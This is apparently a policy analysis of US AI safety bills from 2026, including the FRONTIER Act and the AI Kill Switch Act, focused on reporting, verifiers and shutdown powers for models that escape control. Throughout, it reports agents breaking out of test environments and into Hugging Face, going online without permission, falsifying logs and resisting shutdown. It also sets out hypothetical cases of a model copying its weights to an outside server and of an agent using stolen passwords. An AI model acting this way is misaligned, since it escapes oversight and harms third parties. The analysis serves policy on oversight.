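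A developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, which leaves a gap. A startup that raised $15 billion, spent it all on one very powerful model and sold nothing until the model was finished would stay in the lowest tier because it had no revenue. It would have to report to the government if it lost control of the model, but it would need no framework, no auditor and no summary of the risks from internal use, even though all its use would be internal. The Under Secretary could not close the gap, because the bill allows the thresholds to be raised but not lowered. Congress could close it by letting very high spending alone place a developer in a higher tier.

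### The published framework and the yearly audit

In its framework, a large developer would explain how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, how it tests for those abilities, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it internally. The framework would also cover the security of the model's weights, the use of outside assessors and the response to critical safety incidents. The developer would have to follow the framework and would have 30 days to publish its reasons for any significant change.

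The developer would choose its own danger thresholds. For example, it might promise to install a second monitoring system before using a model internally if the model copies itself to an outside server in more than 5% of test runs. The yearly auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests and installed the second system. A verifier would judge whether 5% was a sensible threshold, but only very large developers would have a verifier.

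Developers can be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their commitments vague. Bullock gave the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms. To address this, the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. Those requirements would strongly affect how much developers disclose about loss of control in their frameworks.

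The bill would bar an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor could see unredacted records, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. The developer would have to publish the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, with redactions for trade secrets, security and public safety.

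### Why internal use matters

Developers usually use a new model internally before they sell it. Their staff may have it write code, run experiments or help train its successor. For that work it may need access to the computers that store its weights and to the software that monitors it, which a customer's chatbot does not have. A model that tried to escape or weaken its monitoring would therefore have its best opportunity inside the company, possibly months before the public knew it existed.

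OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a duty that began at release would never have applied to it. When the bill was introduced, Rep. Lori Trahan's office published a statement that cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors."

Under the bill, developers in every tier would have to report incidents involving models they had not released, and large developers' frameworks would have to cover the decision to use a model internally. Verifiers would assess internal use as well as public release. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule.

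The quarterly summary might not have given much warning in the OpenAI case. A team at the company noticed unauthorized internet access in late May, and the break-in came in July, so a summary sent at the end of June could have mentioned the problem. But the summary covers only catastrophic risks, and a company that had seen agents leave each other notes and go online without permission could have concluded in good faith that this was far from a catastrophic risk. A required list of control failures, however minor, would have been more useful.

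### An escape, day by day

Suppose a very large developer is using an unreleased model to write and test software. On a Friday night, the model copies its weights to a rented server outside the company and runs there all weekend. Nobody has been hurt when an engineer finds the transfer in the logs at nine on Monday morning.

The company now has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it has lost control of the model, so it must report to the Under Secretary by nine on Thursday morning. In the report, the company would give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary would have to review the report, and any state attorney general who had signed up to receive such reports would also get it.

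The Under Secretary could then order a special assessment by a verifier. The bill sets no deadline for ordering or finishing one, so the table uses assumed times of one week for the decision and four weeks for the work. It also applies the deadlines for regular assessments to special ones, although this is not explicit in the bill.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer finds the transfer |
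| 3 | The company's report to the Under Secretary is due |
| 10 | The Under Secretary orders a special assessment (assumed) |
| 38 | The verifier sends its findings to the Under Secretary and the company (assumed) |
| 52 | The company's written response to the verifier is due, 14 days later |
| 59 | The verifier's opinion on that response is due, 7 days later |
| 68 | The company must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the findings |

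If the escaped copy had threatened lives, for instance by interfering with a hospital's computers, the company would have had 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The bill is unclear about whether the company would also have had to tell the Under Secretary. The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a company could argue that telling law enforcement is enough. The sponsors surely did not intend the department to miss the most dangerous cases, and a few extra words would remove the ambiguity.

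A verifier could also act without an order. If it decided that its earlier favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report this. The company would have seven days to respond, and the verifier another seven to give its opinion. This route is faster, but the bill does not require the company to tell its verifier about an escape, so the verifier may not know to request the records it is entitled to see.

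The maximum fine for late reporting is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a company that reported ten days late could be fined up to $10 million. A company just above the revenue threshold for very large developers takes in an average of about $4.6 million a day. Such a company could afford the fine, and the publicity of a federal lawsuit might well deter it more than the fine would.

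The larger weakness is that the company could meet every deadline without fixing anything. It must describe the corrective action it "has taken or intends to take". If the verifier finds those steps inadequate, the company must pass that opinion on, but the bill does not penalize the inadequate steps themselves. Bullock had criticized the June draft for the same problem. The government could fine the company if it had also broken its own published framework, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order if the danger was catastrophic and imminent. If an escape was worrying but not yet catastrophic, and the company had followed its framework, the government might be unable to use either power.

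### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

A verifier would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In symbols, a model passes if

B > p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + …

where B is the expected benefit, each p is the probability of one kind of catastrophe and each L is the loss it would cause.

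The bill does not require anyone to put these quantities in dollars, but comparing them requires a common unit. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion and the only possible catastrophe is an escape that kills a million people. US agencies doing cost-benefit analysis value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which makes the loss $13 trillion. The model breaks even if the probability of the catastrophe is about 1 in 650, so it passes at 1 in 1,000 and fails at 1 in 500.

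No existing test can distinguish those two probabilities. Besides the rate of escape attempts, a verifier would need to know how often an attempt would succeed in real conditions and how often a successful escape would end in mass death. No AI escape has caused a catastrophe, so verifiers have no past cases to study. Estimating the risk from misuse is also hard, but analysts can study past attacks and the people who planned them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, found that the proposal's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits depended on methods "that do not yet exist." Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would need the same methods.

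The benefits are uncertain too. A model's revenue is easier to forecast than its contribution to medicine or science, and only benefits beyond those of existing models should count. Developers also have an incentive to be optimistic. If a developer persuaded the verifier that its model would probably cure a major disease, the test would allow a much greater risk of disaster, because the bill sets no upper limit on risk. Most of the people exposed to that risk would be neither customers nor shareholders, and the test does not account for how the benefits and dangers are shared.

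The test also compares total expected benefits with total expected losses, but many safety decisions are better judged by whether one more precaution is worth its cost. For example, a model with $20 billion in expected benefits and $5 billion in expected catastrophic losses would pass without a $10 million monitoring system that would halve those losses, even though the developer should install it. Courts in negligence cases often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, and the sponsors could add that comparison to the definition.

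The sponsors can answer that every regulator who allows a dangerous product makes a judgment like this, and that writing it down exposes it to criticism. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a license, so it could start with narrower questions than the probability of doom, such as whether a model can escape at all and whether the developer's monitoring would catch it if it tried. If a model repeatedly failed to escape even with expert help, a verifier could reasonably call the risk low without putting a number on it. This approach would work less well as models became more capable and better at recognizing tests.

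The bill also requires the Under Secretary to find, before licensing a verifier, that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach acceptable levels. If nobody has a reliable method for loss of control, an honest Under Secretary might be unable to license anyone. Very large developers must hire a verifier starting a year after one with available capacity is first licensed, so without a license that duty would never begin. Officials would probably accept the best available methods as adequate. Even then, if they issued the first license as soon as the rules were due, developers would not need a verifier until about 18 months after enactment.

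### Verifiers paid by the companies they judge

The developer would choose its verifier and presumably pay it. AI companies also pay their auditors under Illinois's audit law, and Bullock warned that companies will prefer an auditor that causes them little trouble and that auditors will compete to be that auditor. Accountants faced a similar problem before Enron collapsed. In 2002 Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors but created a board to inspect the auditors' work.

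Bullock thought federal licensing could prevent such a race to the bottom. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and could license only verifiers that had shown their independence from the AI industry. The most promising safeguard is that the Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's license if models it had approved fell short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. A verifier would therefore protect itself by reporting problems, even at the risk of annoying a client.

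How well this works depends on whether bad approvals come to light. A model with weak safeguards may, by luck, run for years without an incident, and its lenient verifier would keep its license and attract more clients. Because there are only a handful of very large developers, losing one as a client could also put a verifier out of business. The bill bans result-based fees for the yearly compliance auditors but leaves any such ban for verifiers to the Under Secretary's rules. If the government assigned verifiers and paid them from a fund that all very large developers contributed to, verifiers would have less incentive to please a client. But the government would then be responsible for every assignment, and developers would complain about verifiers they considered incompetent.

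Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomed the bill but warned that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The bill requires developers and verifiers to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. It does not expressly require developers to log what their models do, so a verifier investigating a model's escape might find that the developer never recorded the crucial steps. Some of OpenAI's agents learned to falsify their logs, so a useful rule would require logs that the model cannot change.

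The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over losses that result if a catastrophic risk materializes in a model they assessed. The only exception would be a claim of willful misconduct, brought by a person who suffered serious physical injury or by the representative of someone who died. They would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the verifier's documents until the verifier had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

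This protection covers all carelessness, as well as deliberate wrongdoing that destroys property without seriously injuring anyone. Because it applies only to losses from a catastrophic risk, a careless verifier might face a lawsuit over $10 million in damage but not over $2 billion. A verifier that knowingly misled the government would break the bill's rule against misrepresentation, but the bill sets no fine for this. The verifier could lose its license, and general laws against lying to federal officials could apply.

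The argument for immunity is that there might be no verifiers without it. A small firm of specialists cannot pay for a disaster costing billions, and an insurer would struggle to price a risk that nobody can estimate. The threat of lawsuits might also push verifiers to write heavily qualified reports that reach few conclusions. The immunity does not cover developers, so victims could still sue the company that built the model.

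These are good reasons to limit verifiers' liability, but they do not justify removing their liability for carelessness. Congress could cap damages at an amount that verifiers could insure against, or grant immunity only to those that used reasonable care. Either change would give verifiers a financial reason to be thorough, which matters more when the company under review is also the customer.

### Trahan's November revision

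On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Her revisions dealt with five weak points in the July bill: near misses, deception of developers, incidents that a developer should have known about, evaluator independence, and corrective orders.

A near miss is an attempt that fails. Under the July bill, a model that tried to copy itself out of the company but was blocked by a firewall would probably not have caused a reportable loss of control. If a company's defenses stopped 99 attempts in 100, the government would learn only about the one that succeeded. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. A similar rule for AI could produce too many reports, because testers encourage models to make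 such attempts and many fail. The rule therefore needs a sensible exception for testing, which the OpenAI case showed is hard to write.

The July bill's deception clause was also narrow because it required materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that deceived its developer about a small matter would not have met that standard, although the deception might be the first sign of a serious problem.

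The July deadline ran from when a developer learned the relevant facts. This test was partly objective, because a company that had the facts could not avoid reporting by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion. But it did not cover facts that nobody had looked for. In the hypothetical escape, the company's logs recorded the transfer on Friday night, but the deadline would not have started to run until someone read them. A company that checked its logs once a month would have had weeks longer to report. A duty to report what a developer should have known removes this reward for poor monitoring. It also requires courts to decide how closely a reasonable company watches its models, and they have few accepted standards to guide them.

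Corrective orders address the gap Bullock identified. They let the government require a developer to fix an inadequate safeguard before catastrophe is imminent. Because a verifier's criticism could lead to such an order, the verifier's independence would matter more.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that the revised bill still relied on independent verification organizations and contained no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte did not formally support the bill, though Trahan said they were still talking.

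### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released their outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on the same day as Trahan's summary. Jacobs's office said the bill would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, and would create civil penalties for violations and emergency powers over dangerous models. Maloy said the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. Beyer said the three were still seeking advice on the text from experts and the relevant committees.

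They published that text as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. They had not yet introduced it as a bill. Hashim and colleagues say it goes well beyond Trahan's version. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

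Government evaluators would not depend on a developer for their income, which removes the main objection to paid verifiers. However, the government would need to hire many people with scarce and expensive skills, and evaluators who work inside one company for years can come to share its views. The public would also have to trust the government's claim that the tests were good. Federal employees also have no better way than private verifiers to estimate the probability that an escape will end in catastrophe.

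Testing before internal use would address the period when a developer's control matters most. It is less clear that it would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents got out during an evaluation. Evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the weak isolation, or they might have had the same accident while running a similar test, as Britain's AI Security Institute did.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face, for example, had no contract with OpenAI and had not agreed to take part in the test, yet it had to investigate and repair the damage. Such liability gives developers a reason to contain their models even when no official is watching. It works poorly for the worst cases, since no company could pay for a disaster that killed millions.

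Hashim and colleagues considered limits on the pace of development the draft's most important feature. CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight," which they read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can check them. Limits on computing power would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities, since officials can measure computing power directly. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the office of Sen. Scott Wiener, had proposed a voluntary version, in which companies would agree to pace their work until safety research caught up and let independent bodies verify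 their compliance.

The same week, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a third approach in the MONITOR Act. It would require approval before any release of an advanced model but, like Trahan's bill, would leave the evaluation to independent verification organizations. A verifier's mistake or favoritism would do more harm under Schiff's bill, because its assessment would help determine whether a model reached the public.

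Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though its emergency powers would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues called the delay the Act's biggest problem. Some outside auditing may begin sooner without a new law, because the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

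## Powers to stop a model

Safety plans and incident reports do not stop a model that is already misbehaving. Someone has to be able to shut it down, and the government needs legal authority to order a shutdown if the developer does not want to do it. Such an order is useless if the developer cannot carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act covers both the ability to shut a model down and the authority to order it, while the FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders covers only the authority.

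### What a kill switch would have to do

Lieu and Moran's bill covers AI systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing at current US cloud prices. That is close to the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million if a chip like Nvidia's H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak speed. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before Lieu and Moran's bill applied, unless officials revised the definition.

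Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The rules would require each covered company to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from running;
- cut off all its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

CISA would also have to consider requiring measures milder than a shutdown, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version. The agency would have to weigh the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure.

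The bill does not require companies to test the switch or to keep it out of the model's reach. Developers increasingly use models to write and run their own software, and a model that maintains a company's servers might have access to the program meant to turn it off. CISA could cover both points in its rules, but 90 days is little time for an agency that normally has to propose a rule, take comments and answer them. Three months after the binding rules were due, CISA would publish voluntary technical standards for shutting systems down.

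Another clause excuses any violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a fault found in a drill. But if a shutdown switch failed while a model was attacking a hospital, the company could repair the switch three weeks later and argue that it had not broken the law.

Supporters say the requirement fills a gap in the law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "commonsense safeguard," Roll Call reported, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that "no law guarantees" that the leading companies can shut down a system that has gone out of control. Developers that sell access to a model over the internet can already turn it off by stopping their servers, so the requirement would matter most for finer controls, such as suspending one dangerous pattern of use without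 cutting off other users.

### Orders from Homeland Security

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining, through CISA, that a covered incident "has occurred." The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need court approval or a hearing. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

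The company would have to save the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check, inspecting the site if necessary. The requirement to save the weights is sensible because investigators need to study the model that misbehaved, and a frightened company might delete it.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days. The bill sets no expiration date for an order, so a company that fixed the problem would need the Secretary or the court to lift the order.

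Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described the power as covering models "that the government deems too dangerous." The bill's text is narrower, because it does not let officials act on a prediction. If tests showed that a new model resisted shutdown in half of all trials, the department could not use the power on it, because nothing had happened outside testing. The text is also broader than the sponsors' description. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) refers to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm," but three of the four kinds of covered incident involve no harm.

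A company that lacked the required controls or failed to report an incident could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order could owe up to $20 million a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it could afford to pay the penalty and keep a profitable model running. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and executives are less likely to defy a judge, who can punish them for contempt.

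The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected chair of their caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the bill before the U.S. House would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the model's development, release or internal use. A narrow order might ban one group of users, or bar the model from internet access until the company installs better monitoring.

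The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. A final order would require a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. If the department had published methods for judging such risks, it would also have to apply them and attach the results.

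The table shows the longest the process could take if the company asked for a hearing on the last possible day and the Secretary used all the time allowed.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | The Secretary must have sent a copy to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
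| 40 | The Secretary's decision after the hearing is due |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

A company could shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing immediately, because the order would lapse a week after the Secretary's decision. Delay by the Secretary would also help the company, since there could be no final order without a decision and the provisional order would lapse on day 45. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a company loses if the Secretary fails to answer.

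At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order and give the company the information on which the order was based. The Secretary could renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, but only by making a new finding on current facts. Every order would state what the company had to do to get it lifted, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a request to lift it.

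A company could not escape an order by renaming or slightly changing its model. The order would also cover versions that the company had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and any later model trained in substantial part on the banned model's outputs. Covering these later models is important for loss of control because a model trained on another's outputs can pick up its tendencies as well as its skills.

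Breaking an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted separately. Anyone who willfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years. The maximum daily fine is half of the Kill Switch Act's, but the threat of prison gives executives a personal reason to obey.

### How near does the catastrophe have to be?

For a risk to be "imminent", the FRONTIER Act requires only a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, the risk must exist now, but the harm could be years away, not the days or hours that "imminent" suggests, so the word adds very little to the requirement of a catastrophic risk.

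A developer would reply that Congress must have meant "imminent" to have some effect, and a court might agree. The literal reading also conflicts with the bill's rules for outside verifiers. If any present risk justified an emergency order, the Secretary could suspend a model that a licensed verifier had just approved after finding that its benefits outweighed its risks. The sponsors could settle this by stating whether "imminent" describes the harm or the risk and, if it describes the harm, setting a rough time limit.

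Whether officials must show that harm is close before they act matters more for loss of control than for most other dangers. Officials who learn of a plot to release a virus may be able to say when the attackers plan to act. A model that has evaded its developer's control might do nothing harmful for months, or cause a disaster the same day. If officials had to wait for evidence that harm was close, they would often get it too late.

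### The June export controls

The government has already restricted frontier models without a statute written for the purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic, officials had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it find software flaws and show how to exploit them. The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. Roll Call reported that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check their nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month.

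Export controls were poorly suited to stopping a model because they depend on who receives a technology, and a model with weak safeguards is dangerous no matter who has it, including Americans. The main export-control statute also exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules for how courts review agency action.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which the executive branch, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another law for that purpose, the company could ask a court to declare the action unenforceable. If the bill had been in force in June and officials had feared a billion-dollar cyberattack, they would have needed an emergency order. Anthropic would then have had a written explanation, a right to a hearing and an end date for the restriction. It might still have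 lost its American customers, because the Secretary could still have restricted only foreign users, and Anthropic would still have been unable to identify them.

The clause applies only to actions the government takes at least "in substantial part" because of catastrophic risk. If officials had wanted only to keep a useful technology from foreign rivals, they could still have used export controls. An agency that preferred to avoid hearings and deadlines would have a reason to describe its concern as something other than catastrophic risk. A company could try to prove from emails and memos what officials had really feared, but that would take time, and some of the evidence would be classified.

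The rule also has the odd effect of giving officials fewer legal options when they expect more damage. If they thought a model might cause $100 million in damage, they could use whatever other laws applied, but if they expected $2 billion, they could use only section 8. This restriction is tolerable because an emergency order can take effect immediately. It would be a problem if the government failed to persuade its own hearing officer within 45 days, because no other law would then be available. The sponsors presumably want that result when the evidence is weak.

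If Congress passed both House bills, the exclusivity clause could also limit the Kill Switch Act. Under that clause, no other law would authorize a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the Kill Switch Act does not. Homeland Security could still act on the ground that an incident had occurred. But if its order also warned of a coming catastrophe, as an order about a serious escape probably would, the developer could claim the order was void. Adding an express reference to section 8 to the Kill Switch Act would prevent this.

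### A duty of care and a power to block

Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating another approach in September 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that a bill might appear as early as the following week. No text had been published when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized the terms Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks.

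The plan would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) also reported that they were debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

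A duty of care would shift attention from the model to the company. Officials could ask whether a careful developer, with the same monitoring in place, would have released a model that had tried to copy itself. They would not have to predict a disaster. Courts have long applied similar standards to other dangerous products. But such a standard works best when an industry has settled practices to compare a company with, and AI developers have few for containing a model.

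It is unclear whether the senators meant to cover loss of control. According to Stan, Cruz wrote publicly that the three were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. That focus resembles the weapons-only list in the 2024 Romney framework. A power that applied only to releases would also not cover internal use of a model. Newsquawk (2026), relaying a Punchbowl report, said the senators had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

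### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the draft, officials could stop a company from releasing a model or keeping it in use only when they could point to a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass harm, meaning over 50 deaths or serious injuries or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or "the model evading its developer's controls," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

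These thresholds closely match the FRONTIER Act's. The main difference is who decides. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a FRONTIER Act order alone and defend it later, while Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove the danger to a court before it could block anything (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators, whom the developers might pay. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the Commerce Department.

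The draft was more cautious than Anthropic's public position. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to be able to "block or deter" models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm," while avoiding heavy-handed power. A significant risk need not be imminent. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's June framework named loss of control as one of four catastrophic risks, along with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and AI-accelerated AI development. Politico's list of risks that could justify blocking a model does not include the last of these.

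In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. For example, the Commerce Department used export controls in June to restrict Anthropic's models without first going to court, and a law that allowed blocking only after a court agreed would remove that option.

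Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for offices that had asked to see it, and that it left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a draft is telling lawmakers what it would accept, and that the terms become a starting point for bargaining. Anthropic said it would revise the text.

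The argument for going to court before stopping a model is serious. A president can pressure a cabinet secretary more easily than a judge, and blocking a major product could cost a company billions of dollars. Federal judges can also rule on a request for a temporary restraining order within hours. But they need evidence, and in the first hours after a model escapes, the government may have little more than the company's logs and an engineer's concerns.

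### An agent on other companies' servers

Suppose a very large developer sells a coding agent, and a customer tells it to repair a website without leaving the customer's systems. On Monday the developer's staff discover that the agent was operating on two other companies' servers over the weekend, where it found passwords and used them to open more accounts. It has not hurt anyone or damaged anything, and the model is still running in the developer's data center. The developer could turn the model off, but the agent is one of its most profitable products and the managers want to investigate first.

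| Design | Who could act | What they would have to show | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | That a covered incident has occurred | The same day, once officials know; the company has 15 days to report |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk, on a preliminary view of the facts | The same day, once officials know; the company has 72 hours to report |
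| Senate plan, September 2026 | Not settled | That the model is unsafe, by a standard not yet published | Unknown; the reported power covers release, and this model is already on sale |
| Anthropic's draft | A court, at the government's request | An imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | As soon as the government has evidence and a judge rules |

The Kill Switch Act fits this case best because it depends on what the model did, so officials would not have to predict what it might do next. The company could still argue, as OpenAI might have in July, that the agent was pursuing its assigned goal by forbidden means. That argument would fail if someone had told the agent to shut down and it had interfered, because sabotaging a shutdown is a covered incident whatever the goal.

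Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's case would depend largely on what kind of companies owned the two sets of servers. If both sold shoes, the Secretary would struggle to foresee a billion dollars in damage. If one ran a payment network or held a hospital's records, the case would be much easier to make. The Secretary could also argue that because thousands of customers were using the same model, one agent's behavior was evidence of how the others might behave. That is a good argument for restricting the model's internet access, but a weaker one for banning the model.

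Reporting deadlines may matter more than legal powers. An official who can act within an hour can do little if the company may wait 15 days to tell anyone. Lieu and Moran could fix this by adopting the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline. Victims might also raise the alarm first, as Hugging Face did in July, though they may not know whose model has broken in.

The FRONTIER Act is stronger against a danger discovered before anything goes wrong. If a developer's tests showed that its next model could take over a power grid and would probably try, the Secretary of Commerce could stop the release, while Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident. The SAFE AI Act's power to block releases would also cover this case.

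### Could officials abuse these powers?

A president who disliked an AI company could use a shutdown order to punish it, or threaten one to win concessions. The Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic makes this worry more than theoretical. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) reports that a court struck down that designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the court had found unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but that an appeals court had since upheld a parallel designation under a different law.

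The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this objection by requiring written reasons and notice to Congress, and by banning the use of other laws. Its provisional orders are still a weakness, because no court could review one until a final order replaced it, except to hear a claim that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. The Secretary could therefore stop a product launch for up to 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. The public might not hear about the order either, because the bill requires publication only of final orders. A company that accepted that the law was constitutional but believed the Secretary was punishing it for its politics would not clearly fit the exception, although courts are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims altogether.

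The Secretary could issue a second provisional order only on materially different facts. Still, a 45-day delay could cause a company to lose its lead over a competitor. The court could overturn a final order only if the order was arbitrary or unlawful. To decide that, it would mostly look at whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a rational explanation.

Congress could let the Secretary stop a model at once and require a judge to review the evidence within a week, with the order in force until the judge ruled. The Secretary could then act without a court's prior approval, but would not go unchecked for six weeks. The Kill Switch Act comes closer to this arrangement, since a company can go to the appeals court on the first day, but it sets no deadline for the court to decide.

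### The cost of false alarms

Real catastrophes are rare, so even careful officials would often stop harmless models. Suppose they receive 200 serious warnings a year, of which two are genuine. If they correctly identify 90% of the genuine dangers and wrongly flag 5% of the other warnings, they will issue about 12 orders a year, and about 10 of those will be mistakes.

A mistaken order can still be worth the risk. Leaving aside who bears the costs, stopping a model makes sense if

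p × L > C

where p is the probability of a catastrophe that the order would prevent, L is the loss it would cause and C is the cost of the stoppage. A model that earns $20 billion a year would lose about $2.5 billion in revenue over 45 days. If the feared catastrophe would kill a million people, which US agencies would value at about $13 trillion, stopping the model is justified at a probability of about 1 in 5,000. If it would kill 51 people, just over the FRONTIER Act's threshold, the loss is about $660 million and a full suspension costs more than that even if the deaths are certain. Revenue is a crude measure, since many customers would switch to another model and others might suffer losses far larger than what they pay. But the comparison shows why officials need something between doing nothing and shutting everything down.

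Both House bills allow partial measures. The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to build some of the controls needed to carry them out, and the June episode shows why those controls matter. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary issue an order as narrow as the June export controls, but it would not require companies to be able to comply.

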